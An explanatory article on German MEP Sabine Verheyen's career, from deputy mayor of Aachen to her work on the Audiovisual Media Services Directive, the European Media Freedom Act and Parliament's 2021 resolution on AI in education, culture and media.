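# Sabine Verheyen: from Aachen city politics to Vice-President of the European Parliament

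## Aachen city politics and the first ten years in the European Parliament, 1990–2019

Sabine Verheyen (born 24 October 1964 in Aachen) is a German politician of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) and has been a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) since 2009. She chaired the Committee on Culture and Education (CULT), which also handles media, youth and sport, from 2019 to 2024, and has been Parliament's First Vice-President since July 2024. The European Parliament's *Sabine Verheyen* page lists the budget and artificial intelligence among her duties as Vice-President. She belongs to the EPP Group, the centre-right group in which the CDU sits. The group's *Sabine Verheyen* profile lists her as a full member of the Constitutional Affairs committee and a substitute in CULT.

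An MEP has one vote among several hundred, and most of her other influence comes through committee work. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, Parliament sends the text to the committee that covers the subject. Each political group has a coordinator there, who speaks for the group, organises its work and bargains with the other coordinators over who takes which file. The MEP who gets the file, called the rapporteur, drafts Parliament's version, while the other groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to follow it and negotiate amendments. The committee votes, and the full Parliament, the plenary, can confirm or reject the result. The rapporteur then leads Parliament's team in the trilogue, the closed negotiations with the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Parliament and the Council then hold a final vote on the outcome. The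 rapporteur needs a majority at every stage, and the final law usually contains things she argued against.

Committees can also write reports unprompted, known as own-initiative reports. These go through committee and plenary too, but they result in a non-binding resolution that only asks the Commission or the governments to act. Verheyen has written own-initiative reports as well as legislation.

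### Bürgermeisterin beside an Oberbürgermeister

Verheyen left school in Aachen in 1983 and studied architecture at the city's university of applied sciences, FH Aachen, until 1988, according to LIR Mainz's *Curriculum Vitae* of her. She joined the CDU in 1990 and sat on the city council from 1994 to 2009. In 1999 she became *Bürgermeisterin*, an office she held until 2009, and joined the Euregio Council, the assembly of the cross-border association in which the Aachen region works with its Dutch and Belgian neighbours. In 2001 she joined the board of the CDU in North Rhine-Westphalia, and in 2002 the state board of its municipal policy association, which brings together the party's local politicians.

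Verheyen did not govern Aachen, a city of roughly a quarter of a million people, during her ten years as *Bürgermeisterin*. English-language biographies from the EPP Group, LIR Mainz and the European Internet Forum (*Speaker profile*) translate the title as "mayor", which suggests that she did. The City of Aachen's list of Lord Mayors (*Oberbürgermeister*) since 1814 shows Jürgen Linden in office from 1989 to 2009, at first in an honorary capacity and from 1995 full-time. Council minutes from Stadt Aachen (2004) record that Linden won the election for the full-time post in the first round on 26 September 2004 and was installed at the new council's first meeting on 13 October.

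The two titles come from the state's municipal code. The head of the administration is called the *Bürgermeister* in a small town and the *Oberbürgermeister* in a large city such as Aachen, where the shorter title goes to deputies whom the council elects from among its members. These honorary deputies chair council meetings and represent the city in public when the *Oberbürgermeister* cannot, but a full-time official stands in as head of the administration. The agenda of Landeshauptstadt Düsseldorf (2020), another city in the state, lists the *Oberbürgermeister*'s oath before the new council, then the council's decision on the number of honorary deputies, and then their election.

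Aachen had the same arrangement. In October 2009, as Linden handed over to the Christian Democrat Marcel Philipp, the municipal newsletter, Stadt Aachen's *stadtseiten* (2009), printed a directory of councillors. It gives the Green councillor Hilde Scheidt as *Bürgermeisterin* and, by occupation, a medical technical assistant. (The titles confuse Germans too. The newsletter's own interviewer asks Philipp about becoming *Bürgermeister*.)

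Verheyen, a Christian Democrat, was deputy mayor of Aachen for ten years under Linden, a Social Democrat. Her website calls her a former *Bürgermeisterin der Stadt Aachen* (Verheyen, 2022), which can only mean the deputy's post because Linden was *Oberbürgermeister* (Lord Mayor) throughout. Powerbase, a wiki about lobbying, also lists her in its entry *Sabine Verheyen* as company secretary at the firm Cavotec Aixrail from 2001 to 2006, a job that would be hard to combine with running a city. As deputy mayor, she represented the city but had no executive power over it. She continued to work on local policy in Brussels, where she has been municipal policy spokesperson of the German Christian Democrats in the EPP Group since 2009.

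### The 2009 election and the first term

German voters choose a party list at European elections and cannot change the order of the names on it. The CDU draws up one list per state, except in Bavaria, where its sister party, the CSU, stands instead. Verheyen was a candidate on the North Rhine-Westphalia list, which won 2,091,945 of 5,504,000 valid votes on 7 June 2009, according to the final count in Landeswahlleiterin Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Wahl zum Europäischen Parlament am 7. Juni 2009* (2009).

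That was 38.0% of the vote, well above the CDU's 30.7% nationally but down from 44.9% in the state five years earlier, as the federal figures in Der Bundeswahlleiter's *Wahl der Abgeordneten des Europäischen Parlaments aus der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2009) show. In Aachen the party fell further, from 42.8% to 34.2%, according to Statistik.NRW. The state supplied about a quarter of the CDU's national vote, enough for roughly nine of the party's 34 seats. Those seats went to candidates in list order, so the local result hardly mattered to an Aachen candidate.

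In her first term Verheyen was a full member of CULT and a substitute on the committees for regional development and for the internal market and consumer protection. The internal market seat mattered more later, because much of EU digital law passes through that committee. According to her European Internet Forum profile, she also sat on the conciliation committee for the telecom package, a set of laws on phone and internet networks. Conciliation is the last attempt at agreement when Parliament and Council still differ after two readings. In 2009 the remaining dispute was over what safeguards users should have before a government could cut off their internet access. That year she also joined Parliament's annual delegation to the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations conference.

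By the end of the term, media policy had become her main subject. In March 2014 Parliament adopted her own-initiative report on a "fully converged audiovisual world", where broadcasts and internet video reach people on the same screen. The report responded to a Commission consultation paper and had no legal force. After the 2014 election she became the EPP Group's coordinator in CULT and held that post until the committee made her its chair in 2019. The largest law before the committee in those five years dealt with the same problem as her report, and she handled it herself.

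### Television and streaming under unequal rules

The Audiovisual Media Services Directive (AVMSD) sets the EU's common rules for television and video on demand, which each member state writes into its own law. The version in force in 2016 predated Netflix's arrival in Europe and treated similar programmes very differently depending on how they reached the viewer. Broadcasters had to reserve most of their airtime for European works where practicable, and could fill at most 12 minutes of any hour with advertising. On-demand services had only a general duty to promote European works, with no set quota. Sites such as YouTube, which organise other people's videos without choosing them, largely fell outside the directive.

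The country-of-origin principle was a further difficulty. Under this principle, a media company follows the law of the state where it has its seat, which spares it from complying with more than two dozen national rulebooks. But a government that required domestic services to help fund film production had no secure way to charge foreign competitors serving the same viewers.

The Commission proposed a revision on 25 May 2016. About three weeks later, CULT had two rapporteurs for it, Verheyen and Petra Kammerevert of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D). Both had asked for the job. Stupp pointed out in the EurActiv article *Lobbyists Swamp MEPs Over ‘Netflix Bill’* that they came from Parliament's two largest groups, which would make a majority easier to find. Both also came from North Rhine-Westphalia, and some people feared a German law for Europe. Verheyen replied that "with a national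 approach you won't get a majority in this house".

The two rapporteurs were each receiving several meeting requests a day, so they invited lobbyists to three joint sessions in late June, with about 40 people in each and one representative per organisation. Verheyen said the format would give "a more balanced approach". Some lobbyists complained to Stupp that they had too little time to prepare their papers, and that a few minutes each in front of their opponents could not replace a private conversation. They were right that speaking time was short, since 40 people in a two-hour session get three minutes each. But a group session lets everyone hear what the others are asking for, which private meetings do not.

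The rapporteurs had planned a vote in the CULT committee for 13 October 2016, but it took place on 25 April 2017, by which time Kammerevert was chairing the committee. The Commission had proposed that European works make up at least 20% of an on-demand catalogue, and the committee raised the minimum to 30%. The Commission also wanted to replace the hourly advertising limit with a daily one, to which the committee added a limit for prime time.

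Verheyen defended both changes in a press release from the EPP Group (2017). She argued that the figure should rise because many platforms already exceeded 20%, and that European film-makers needed a fair chance against "mass content from big production houses often located outside Europe". The first argument is stronger, since a quota that most services already meet changes little except for those below it. But it doesn't show whether 30% would lead to new productions or only to the purchase of old ones. On advertising, she spoke of protecting viewers at peak hours. Her general principle was "similar rules to similar services".

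Trilogue negotiators reached agreement in the first half of 2018. On 2 October 2018 the plenary adopted the directive by 452 votes to 132, with 65 abstentions, and the Council approved it in November. Member states had until September 2020 to change their laws.

| | Before | Commission's proposal, 2016 | Final directive, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European works on demand | General duty to promote them | At least 20% of the catalogue | At least 30% of the catalogue, in a prominent place |
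| Payments towards production | No clear basis for charging services based abroad | States may charge services that target their viewers from abroad | The same, on revenue earned in that state |
| Television advertising | 20% of each hour | 20% of the period from 7:00 to 23:00 | 20% from 6:00 to 18:00, and 20% from 18:00 to midnight |
| Video-sharing platforms | Largely outside the directive | Duties to protect minors and act against incitement to hatred | Wider duties, which also cover terrorist content, child abuse material and advertising |

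Under the Commission's plan, a channel could have shown 192 minutes of advertising between morning and late evening, with no separate limit for prime time. In the final compromise, Parliament secured a cap of 72 minutes between 6 p.m. and midnight. That is the same total as under the old hourly rule, but channels can now group the minutes around their most popular programmes, which gives broadcasters most of the flexibility they wanted.

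Under guidelines that the Commission issued in 2020, a service must meet the 30% quota separately in each national catalogue, with each film and each season of a series counting as one title. For example, a streaming service with 4,000 titles in Germany, 800 of them European, has a share of 20%, which would have satisfied the Commission's original proposal. To comply with the directive, it can replace 400 non-European titles with European ones, which gives 1,200 out of 4,000. If it keeps all its existing titles, it must add 572 European ones, because each addition also enlarges the total (1,372 out of 4,572 is just over 30%). It can also comply by deleting 1,334 non-European titles without adding any.

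The last option shows the rule's weakness. The quota measures the make-up of a catalogue, so a service can meet it without financing any new productions. A cheap old film counts as much as an expensive new season. "European" also covers non-EU countries that have signed a Council of Europe convention on television, so British series still count after Brexit. The duty of prominence makes up for some of this, since a service may not hide its European titles, but the directive sets no numerical standard for prominence. Services with a low turnover or a small audience are exempt.

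Under the rule on financial contributions, which funds new work, each state may require services to pay into a film fund or invest directly in productions. In early 2026, Germany's government agreed on a plan to require streaming services and broadcasters to invest 8% of their German revenue in local and European content, UKCCD (2026) reports. Local producers cautiously welcomed the plan, but streaming companies and commercial broadcasters objected.

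The American government objects to such obligations altogether. After a Trump administration memo threatened the directive in February 2025, the French Socialist Emma Rafowicz and more than fifty other MEPs wrote to the Commission to defend the directive, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs call on Commission to defend European audiovisual production*. Agence Europe describes the directive as imposing funding obligations on foreign platforms, but it only permits national governments to impose them, so the American objection is as much to the policies of individual member states as to EU law.

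The directive regulates how video-sharing platforms organise their services, but not the choice of videos. Platforms must offer ways to report harmful videos, age checks or parental controls where minors are at risk, and a means for uploaders to declare advertising. They face no quota of European works and no limit on advertising minutes, so Verheyen's principle of similar rules for similar services became law only in part. The remaining differences are the starting point for the next revision. The German media authorities (2025) called in December for content rules that apply regardless of technology or provider. *Platforms, influencers, AI services need stricter EU media rules, Germany says* (Tar, 2026) described German proposals to tighten the duties of platforms and influencers and to relax outdated restrictions on broadcasters.

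### The seat at WDR

On 13 June 2016, within days of the rapporteurs' appointment, Chris Spillane reported in Politico that both sat on the board of the German public broadcaster Westdeutscher Rundfunk (WDR). WDR serves North Rhine-Westphalia and is the largest member of the national public network ARD.

"Board" is a loose word for WDR's Broadcasting Council (*Rundfunkrat*), a supervisory assembly to which the state parliament and a range of social organisations send members to represent the public. It elects the director-general and oversees the programmes, but does not manage the company. Verheyen had belonged to it since 2003. Stupp calls Kammerevert a board member and Verheyen a substitute member, who steps in when a full member is absent. Powerbase, citing Verheyen's declaration of financial interests of February 2012, calls her an "acting member", which looks like a clumsy translation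 of *stellvertretendes Mitglied*, or deputy member. The declaration put the seat in income category 1, which at the time meant €500 to €1,000 a month. Parliament's register had already shown the seat for four years.

The objection remains despite the disclosure, because the directive governs both WDR and the companies that compete with it for viewers, and some of its provisions favour public broadcasters. Kammerevert had argued since 2013 for "findability", meaning that television sets and platforms should make certain content easy to reach. The final directive allows member states to require prominence for services of general interest, and Germany's federal states have since used this power to benefit public channels, including WDR's. The evening advertising cap also cost WDR nothing, because ARD's main channel carries no commercials after eight o'clock.

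Several facts support the other side. The revision loosened advertising rules for commercial broadcasters, and its prominence clause does not oblige any state to act. Members of the Broadcasting Council own no part of WDR and do not share in its income. The text also had to pass a committee, a plenary and 28 governments, most of which had no reason to care about a broadcaster in Cologne.

Parliament's code of conduct at the time defined a conflict of interest as a personal interest that could improperly influence an MEP's work. It relied on disclosure rather than exclusion, so a declared deputy seat did not disqualify an MEP from being rapporteur. The code did not settle whether it was wise to give the file to two members of the same broadcaster's council, a question the EPP and S&D groups could have avoided by choosing one rapporteur from elsewhere. Verheyen's assurance to Stupp that there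 would be no purely German approach addressed the concern about nationality but not the one about WDR.

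## Chairing the culture committee and negotiating the Media Freedom Act, 2019–2024

The members of the culture committee (CULT) elected Verheyen as their chair after the 2019 European election. The results of such votes are usually predictable, because the political groups agree beforehand which of them gets which committee, roughly in proportion to their size. The chair convenes and runs the meetings, prepares the agenda with the coordinators, and represents the committee to the Commission, the Council and the rest of Parliament. The chair also normally presides over Parliament's team in trilogues, although the rapporteur leads the negotiation.

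All this gives a chair early information and some control over timing, but little power over content. The coordinators assign the files, and a majority of the committee can outvote the chair on any of them. A chair can also serve as rapporteur, and Verheyen did so on four files.

The treaties leave most lawmaking in CULT's fields to the member states. The EU can pay for student exchanges, for example, but cannot harmonise school curricula. Much of the committee's legislation therefore concerns spending programmes. Media policy is the main exception, since broadcasts and online platforms cross borders and fall under internal market rules. Other committees led on the big digital laws of the term, including the Digital Services Act for online platforms and the AI Act, and CULT gave opinions on them.

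### The pandemic and the budgets

Covid-19 reached Europe less than a year into the term and closed most of the institutions in CULT's remit. The European Parliament's *CULT Activity Report 2019-2024* (2024), which the committee's staff compiled and Verheyen introduced, lists the committee's responses. One was a small law that gave the European Capitals of Culture more time. Under it, Rijeka and Galway kept their 2020 title until April 2021, and three later cities postponed their year. In non-binding resolutions, CULT also called on governments to spend at least 2% of their EU recovery money on culture and 10% on education.

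In her foreword Verheyen credits the committee with "doubling the funding for key education and culture programmes", but the increases given later in the same document are smaller. The budget of Erasmus+, which pays for study and training abroad, rose by around 60% in real terms for 2021–2027. Parliament had asked for €2.8 billion for Creative Europe, the fund for culture and film, which would have doubled its budget. The fund received €2.2 billion, an increase of a little under 60%. By late 2023 the committee was complaining that inflation had absorbed much of the increase.

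Milan Zver, a Slovenian member of the EPP Group, negotiated Erasmus+, and the Italian Social Democrat Massimiliano Smeriglio negotiated Creative Europe. Verheyen was not the lead negotiator for either programme. CULT had voted on both in February 2019, before she became chair, and the talks with the Council then lasted until the end of 2020.

### Youth and history

Verheyen was the rapporteur for the decision that made 2022 the European Year of Youth. CULT voted on it in November 2021 and it became law by the end of the year, which is very fast for an EU file. The decision provided for conferences, events and policy initiatives for young people, funded by existing EU programmes. Its most concrete lasting result is the "youth check", an assessment of how new EU legislation will affect young people. Verheyen wrote that the next Parliament would have to show "that we take youth participation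 seriously".

Parliament adopted Verheyen's own-initiative report on European historical consciousness on 17 January 2024, with support from across the political spectrum. An earlier draft on European historical memory had failed in 2013 because it dealt with what Europeans should remember, and the political groups could not overcome their ideological differences. Verheyen focused instead on how to remember, calling on Europeans to look at their past critically and from beyond a national point of view. By the committee's account, her report passes no judgement on particular historical experiences. MEPs have long disagreed, for instance, over how to weigh Communist crimes against Nazi ones, and a resolution on method can win votes from both camps because it leaves that dispute unsettled.

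In 2021 she also became a deputy chair of the CDU in North Rhine-Westphalia, and after the 2022 state election she took part in the coalition talks with the Greens on culture and media. German states make their own broadcasting law, so media policy is a substantial subject in such talks, and the states would look closely at any EU law on the media.

### A media law built on the internal market

The Commission proposed the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA) in September 2022, and Verheyen became its rapporteur. Unlike the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which she had negotiated in the previous term, EMFA is a regulation and applies directly in every member state. In the final plenary debate, she named "the murder in Malta" and threats to press freedom in Hungary as reasons for the act. A car bomb had killed the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia in 2017. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's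 government had brought public broadcasting under its influence and spent its advertising money on friendly outlets.

The EU has no general power to protect press freedom inside its member states. The Commission therefore based the proposal on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, arguing that political interference also distorts competition. A newspaper that depends on government advertising, for example, has an unfair advantage over one that has to find customers. Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, objected in late 2022 that the EU was exceeding its powers. Partly in response to such concerns, Verheyen said after the committee vote that CULT had strengthened the proposal while "not weakening our unique cultural differences".

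CULT adopted its draft on 7 September 2023 by 24 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions (European Parliament, *Media Freedom Act* press release, September 2023). The plenary confirmed Parliament's position on 3 October by 448 votes to 102, with 75 abstentions (European Parliament, *Media Freedom Act* press release, October 2023). The Council had been ready to negotiate since June, and the informal deal came on 15 December, according to European Sources Online. Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024 by 464 votes to 92, with 65 abstentions (European Parliament, *Media Freedom Act* press release, March 2024). Support had grown slightly since October, although Parliament had given up several of its demands in the negotiations.

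### Spyware and Article 4

The Committee on Civil Liberties, not CULT, led on the most disputed part of the law, Article 4, which protects journalists' sources. Agence Europe's *‘Media Freedom Act’, MEPs specify exceptions to prohibited practices* reports that the committee had exclusive competence for this part, which meant CULT had to accept its amendments there without a vote. The committee adopted a text by the Romanian liberal Ramona Strugariu on 18 July 2023. Verheyen was responsible for the law as a whole and defended it in public.

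In its final form, Article 4 of the *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) forbids EU member states to make journalists reveal their sources. They may not detain journalists, search their homes and offices or intercept their messages to identify those sources. They also may not install spyware, which exploits security flaws to read a phone's messages or switch on its microphone. The protection extends to people who may know about sources through their relationship with a journalist, such as technical staff or a live-in partner.

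A government can depart from these prohibitions if national or EU law provides for the measure, an overriding public interest justifies it in the individual case, and it is proportionate. A court or another independent authority must also approve the measure in advance or, in urgent cases, without undue delay afterwards. Spyware must meet the same conditions and can be used only to investigate a journalist or another protected person for a crime on the European arrest warrant list with a maximum sentence of at least three years, or for another serious crime with a maximum of at least five years. It is not allowed if a search or an interception would be enough.

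Journalists' unions, publishers, broadcasters and digital rights groups had campaigned for a total ban on using spyware against journalists. In its October 2023 statement on the *EMFA*, the European Federation of Journalists praised much of Parliament's position but regretted that it still allowed spyware as a "last resort". Parliament's text ruled out using spyware to access journalistic sources, but the federation doubted that anyone could guarantee this with such intrusive technology. That doubt is reasonable, because police can limit an office search to one folder, while spyware on a phone exposes everyone its owner has written to.

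The final text no longer contains the promise, and more kinds of crime can justify spyware than Parliament's publicity suggested. The press releases of 2023 gave terrorism and human trafficking as examples, but the arrest-warrant list has 32 categories, including fraud, corruption and product piracy. In March 2024 Parliament announced that targets would have the right to learn of the surveillance afterwards. EMFA provides for this through an older directive on police data, which lets authorities delay or restrict the notice. After the final vote, Radel-Cormann (2024) reported in *EMFA* that a coalition of 21 media organisations deplored the exception.

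Defenders of the compromise can point out that EMFA gives no government a new power to spy, because surveillance still needs a basis in other law, and a country that bans spyware against journalists can keep its ban. In countries without such a ban, EMFA sets minimum conditions that did not exist before. A total ban would have needed the consent of the governments, and the treaties make national security their sole responsibility. The Council had wanted to exempt national security from Article 4 explicitly. It settled for a sentence under which the member states' responsibilities under the treaties "are respected", and the courts will have to decide how much that covers.

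On balance, the compromise is better for journalists than no rule, but its value depends on the authority that approves the surveillance. Independent judges would probably have refused the worst requests anyway, and the safeguard may protect journalists very little where the government controls the courts.

### Broadcasters, owners and regulators

Article 5 is meant to stop governments from disciplining public broadcasters by replacing their managers or cutting their budgets. States must appoint managers through open procedures, for terms long enough to make them independent, and can dismiss them early only if they no longer meet criteria fixed in advance. Funding must be "adequate, sustainable and predictable", and an independent body must monitor compliance with these rules and publish its findings. Parliament wanted to require budgets covering several years, but the final law only states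 a preference for them in its recitals, which explain the law and are not binding. The guarantees also cover Verheyen's old broadcaster, WDR, though German constitutional law already gave it most of them.

The rules on ownership apply to private media as well. Every media company must publish the names of its owners, including those who own it through other firms, and the amount of state advertising it receives. Member states must collect the information in national databases. The Commission had proposed ownership disclosure only for news and current affairs. CULT extended it to all media, and the extension became law.

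Parliament did less well on state advertising. It had proposed capping each outlet's share of an authority's advertising spending in a country at 15%, but the final law has no cap. Authorities must award the money by public criteria and disclose each year whom they paid and how much, and member states must "seek to ensure" that the money reaches a wide range of media. A government can still favour friendly outlets under these rules.

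The Commission's draft already included the European Board for Media Services, as the EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)457* shows. The Board consists of the national media regulators, with one vote per country, and decides by a two-thirds majority, or 18 of 27. It gives non-binding opinions on matters such as media mergers and national measures that threaten a media company's business in the EU. Parliament wanted the Board to be legally independent of the Commission and to have a standing group of outside experts. Under the compromise, the Commission provides the secretariat, which takes instructions only from the Board. The compromise also replaces the expert group Parliament wanted with a duty to consult the industry on subjects beyond broadcasting and video.

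### Before a platform removes an article

Article 18 covers very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A newspaper that wants the article's protection must first declare to the platform that it publishes its ownership data, is editorially independent of governments and parties, and answers to a regulator or a recognised press council.

It must also declare that it provides no AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. A newsroom can still publish machine-written text, and Article 18 does not require a label. Because either review or editorial control is enough, an editor who sets up automatic football reports and never reads them could still argue that they are under editorial control. A platform with reasonable doubts about a newspaper's regulator or press council must ask the body concerned, but it has no such duty for the statement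 on AI. The platform must publish the declaration, so readers and competitors can at least challenge it.

Suppose the newspaper then posts footage of a shelled hospital, and the platform thinks the video breaks its rules on graphic violence. Before removing the video or making it harder to find, the platform must send its reasons and give the newspaper 24 hours to reply, or less in a crisis. After that, it can still remove the video. If the newspaper complains, the platform must give the complaint priority. If such removals keep happening without good grounds, the newspaper can demand talks with the platform and ask the Board for an opinion. Parliament's version would also have let a platform pass a disputed case to the national regulator for a final decision, but the adopted law does not include that option.

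The waiting period does not apply to illegal content, to measures that protect minors or to a platform's legal duty to reduce "systemic risks". Disinformation can be such a risk, so a platform that calls a report disinformation may be able to skip the procedure. But an unconditional right to stay online would also have protected propaganda outlets that pose as newspapers.

Early assessments of the law are critical. It leaves essential steps of the procedure to the platforms, and *Institutionalising platform dependence* (van Drunen, 2026) argues that this risks entrenching the power over journalism that the law was meant to limit. By September 2026 the platforms had published their first transparency reports, with figures on how often they had restricted media content. *Ein Privileg, das kaum ankommt* ("a privilege that hardly arrives"; Pitz, 2026) found that these reports give an incomplete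 picture. Without full figures, it is impossible to tell whether the 24-hour period changes many decisions.

### In force, but not everywhere in practice

EMFA's rules on the Board applied from February 2025, and most of the rest, including the protection of sources and the platform procedure, from 8 August 2025. Verheyen, by then Vice-President of Parliament, said in the European Parliament's release *Media Freedom Act enters into application to support democracy and journalism* (2025) that the law's "true value will be measured in action, not words" and that the real work was to make every member state implement it fully. She chairs the working group through which Parliament monitors implementation. The group can question and criticise governments, but only the Commission can start infringement proceedings against them on the EU's behalf, and EMFA contains no fines.

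Although a regulation needs no national law to take effect, much of EMFA requires governments to set something up, such as an ownership database, a monitor for public broadcasting or a procedure for assessing media mergers. Late in 2025 most member states were still adapting their rules, and Hungary had asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the regulation.

Hungary has since changed course under a new government. The European Federation of Journalists' statement *Hungary* (2026), dated 6 November, describes rapid and significant changes in that government's first six months. It reports that a press freedom mission welcomed the first reforms and asked for consultation and safeguards in the second phase. Because a new government made these changes, they are weak evidence that EMFA can influence a government that does not want to comply.

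## Artificial intelligence in schools, culture and media: the 2021 resolution and what followed

The first of the four files that Verheyen handled as both chair and rapporteur dealt with artificial intelligence (AI). The Commission had outlined a possible AI law in a white paper of February 2020, and CULT followed with an own-initiative report on what AI meant for education, culture and the audiovisual sector. The white paper had not made culture a priority, and MEPs complained about that in the final, non-binding resolution.

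Four other committees sent opinions, and Parltrack, a website that tracks files through Parliament, lists 583 amendments. CULT adopted the report on 16 March 2021 by 25 votes to none, with 4 abstentions, according to EBX News' *EP Culture and Education Committee* (2021). The plenary adopted it on 19 May by 623 votes to 12, with 61 abstentions. MEPs held a single vote on the whole text, so the committee's wording was unchanged.

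The day before, in the EPP Group's *Regulated Artificial Intelligence is the future of education and culture* (2021), Verheyen called AI "a good servant but a bad master". For example, she thought software that identifies the needs of children with learning difficulties could help them greatly, provided a qualified teacher always oversaw it. She also asked governments to pay for school equipment and teacher training, and wanted people to know why an online service offers them one thing rather than another.

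The resolution is a less direct guide to her views than those remarks, because some of its best-known demands came from elsewhere. The passage against facial recognition in schools, for instance, repeats almost word for word the opinion that the Czech liberal Ondřej Kovařík drafted for the Civil Liberties committee. Her own views are clearer in the explanatory statement, which she wrote as rapporteur and which was not put to a vote. It was published with the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector* (2021). There she proposed an "AI observatory" to scrutinise AI in the cultural and creative sectors, an idea missing from the resolution. She also wrote that the "lack of access to personal data on students" would probably hold back AI in education. She wanted safeguards for that data, but the resolution puts more emphasis than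 she did on how strictly the law protects it.

### What Parliament asked for

Under paragraph 43, the strictest passage on schools, AI systems must not take any final decision that could affect a student's opportunities, such as a final evaluation, "without full human supervision". Teachers must control any use of AI with pupils, and humans must always be able to correct the system. Paragraph 34 adds that AI must not replace teachers or come at the expense of in-person teaching, especially in early childhood, when children learn empathy and cooperation from the people around them.

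Paragraph 45 recommends a ban on automated biometric identification, such as facial recognition, on educational and cultural premises "unless its use is allowed by law". This exception greatly weakens the recommendation, because a government could still allow facial recognition in schools by passing a law, although it would have to respect EU data protection rules.

In paragraph 44 MEPs expressed "serious concern" that schools were coming to depend on a few dominant education-technology companies. They wanted the EU to examine those companies under competition law and to support smaller European suppliers. In paragraph 46 they added that technology used by public schools should be based on open-source software, which a school can inspect and move to another supplier.

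Another demand in the resolution is in tension with this one. In paragraph 33, the "real objective" of AI in schools is to make education as individualised as possible, with material that fits each pupil's strengths and weaknesses. Verheyen acknowledges in her explanatory statement that this requires large amounts of personal data. A company that has recorded a child's mistakes for six years can tailor exercises better than a new supplier can, which makes it harder for the school to switch. Open-source software helps only if the school can take the data with it, and Parliament does call for data from educational AI to be interoperable.

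MEPs were mostly hopeful about AI in culture, and saw uses for it in restoring monuments, tracing stolen artefacts and subtitling European films. They were more worried about the algorithms that determine what viewers see. Under paragraph 77 of the resolution, recommendations should be explainable and transparent "where possible", users should have the right to opt out of them, and services should not design their recommendation systems to promote only the most popular works.

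Paragraph 80 ties the point to the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which Verheyen had negotiated three years earlier. A streaming service whose catalogue is 30% European meets the directive's quota. But if its home page shows each viewer 20 titles, and the algorithm picks them by past clicks, a fan of American thrillers may never see a European film. MEPs therefore asked for indicators to measure how diverse the recommendations are. This is one of the resolution's more useful ideas, because it would make the directive's vague duty to give European works prominence more concrete.

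For all of these areas, paragraph 23 proposes general rules for every use of AI, supplemented by rules for particular sectors such as audiovisual media.

### Marking a final exam

Suppose a school has 200 essays from a final history exam, which would take a teacher 50 hours to mark at 15 minutes each. The school buys a system that proposes marks for all of them within minutes. Paragraph 43 forbids issuing those marks without full human supervision, but the resolution does not define that term.

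If supervision means that a teacher must mark every essay again, the AI provides only a second opinion and saves no time, but if a teacher only has to approve the list, one signature is enough and the supervision is a formality. Cabrera Blázquez (2021), in *European Parliament*, a legal note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, summarises the demand as requiring that teachers always be able to correct what the AI decides. That is weaker than requiring teachers to decide themselves, since they can only correct errors that somebody notices.

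A school might compromise and have a teacher mark 20 randomly chosen essays, which takes five hours. If the system has misjudged ten of the 200 essays, the sample will contain one of them on average, and there is about a one in three chance that it contains none. Some pupils whose misjudged essays were not checked may miss out on a university place as a result. According to the resolution, EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention and an explanation when a machine alone takes such a decision, but pupils would have to suspect a mistake before they appealed.

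The errors may not be random either. A system trained on old exam papers will tend to repeat the habits of the people who marked them, including any prejudice against pupils who write an unusual kind of German or French. Paragraph 42 asks for a review of training data for this reason. This review happens before the exam and covers all pupils, so it may do more good than having a tired teacher check the marks afterwards.

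### Two answers on high risk

The white paper had proposed strict duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, and the resolution is inconsistent about whether these uses should include education. Recital R, in the introductory part, states that AI in education "should be classified as high risk", and in paragraph 12 Parliament calls on the Commission to include it. In paragraph 42, however, Parliament asks the Commission to assess the level of risk to determine whether it should be included, which would be unnecessary if that were already settled.

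Paragraphs 12 and 42 give the same two reasons in nearly the same words: education serves the public good, and data about learners is sensitive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, had already given both reasons for the firm demand in her draft opinion for the Internal Market committee. The drafting history suggests that CULT adopted her sentence along with a softened version of it, and that nobody removed either.

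In the Civil Liberties committee, Roberta Metsola of the EPP Group, now Parliament's President, had proposed softer wording that merely asked the Commission "to consider whether" to include education, according to Parltrack's *14 Amendments of Roberta METSOLA related to 2020/2017(INI)*. The committee settled on including it, but "limited to areas posing significant risks". This was the most practical of the versions, because software that draws up a timetable does not need the same scrutiny as software that decides who gets into university.

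### Deepfakes that were "easy to spot"

The passages on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI) are inconsistent too. Recital AN calls them an imminent threat to democracy but adds that "most deepfake material is easy to spot" and that detection tools generally work. In the explanatory statement to the same report, Verheyen wrote that humans "cannot distinguish deepfakes from authentic content."

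Her claim was an overstatement in 2021, when many face swaps still had blurred edges and odd blinking, but it has proved much more accurate than the recital. In 2025 Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 began turning a typed description into a short video with matching speech, so making a convincing fake no longer takes special skill. Paragraph 91 did contain the correct prediction that forgers would train their systems to evade detection.

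The recital also did not cover harm that doesn't depend on deception. A sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl humiliates her even if every classmate knows it is fake. In June 2026 Parliament voted to prohibit AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

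### Comparison with the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, two days after CULT tabled its report and four weeks before the plenary vote. EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* had mentioned in its coverage of the committee vote that a proposal was due in April. The plenary's call for the Commission to propose a "futureproof legal framework for AI" therefore came too late to shape the draft. Commission officials could have read the committee's version beforehand, but there is no evidence that it changed what they wrote.

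The table sets the resolution beside the Commission's draft and the law that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024.

| Subject | Resolution, May 2021 | Commission's draft, April 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in education | High-risk (recital R, paragraph 12), or assess whether it is (paragraph 42) | High-risk for admissions and for assessing students | High-risk also for steering learning, choosing a student's level of education and monitoring exams |
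| Decisions on students | None final without full human supervision | Human oversight of high-risk systems | The same, plus a right to an explanation of certain decisions |
| Biometric identification in schools | Ban unless a law allows it | No rule specific to schools; remote identification high-risk | No rule specific to schools; remote identification generally high-risk |
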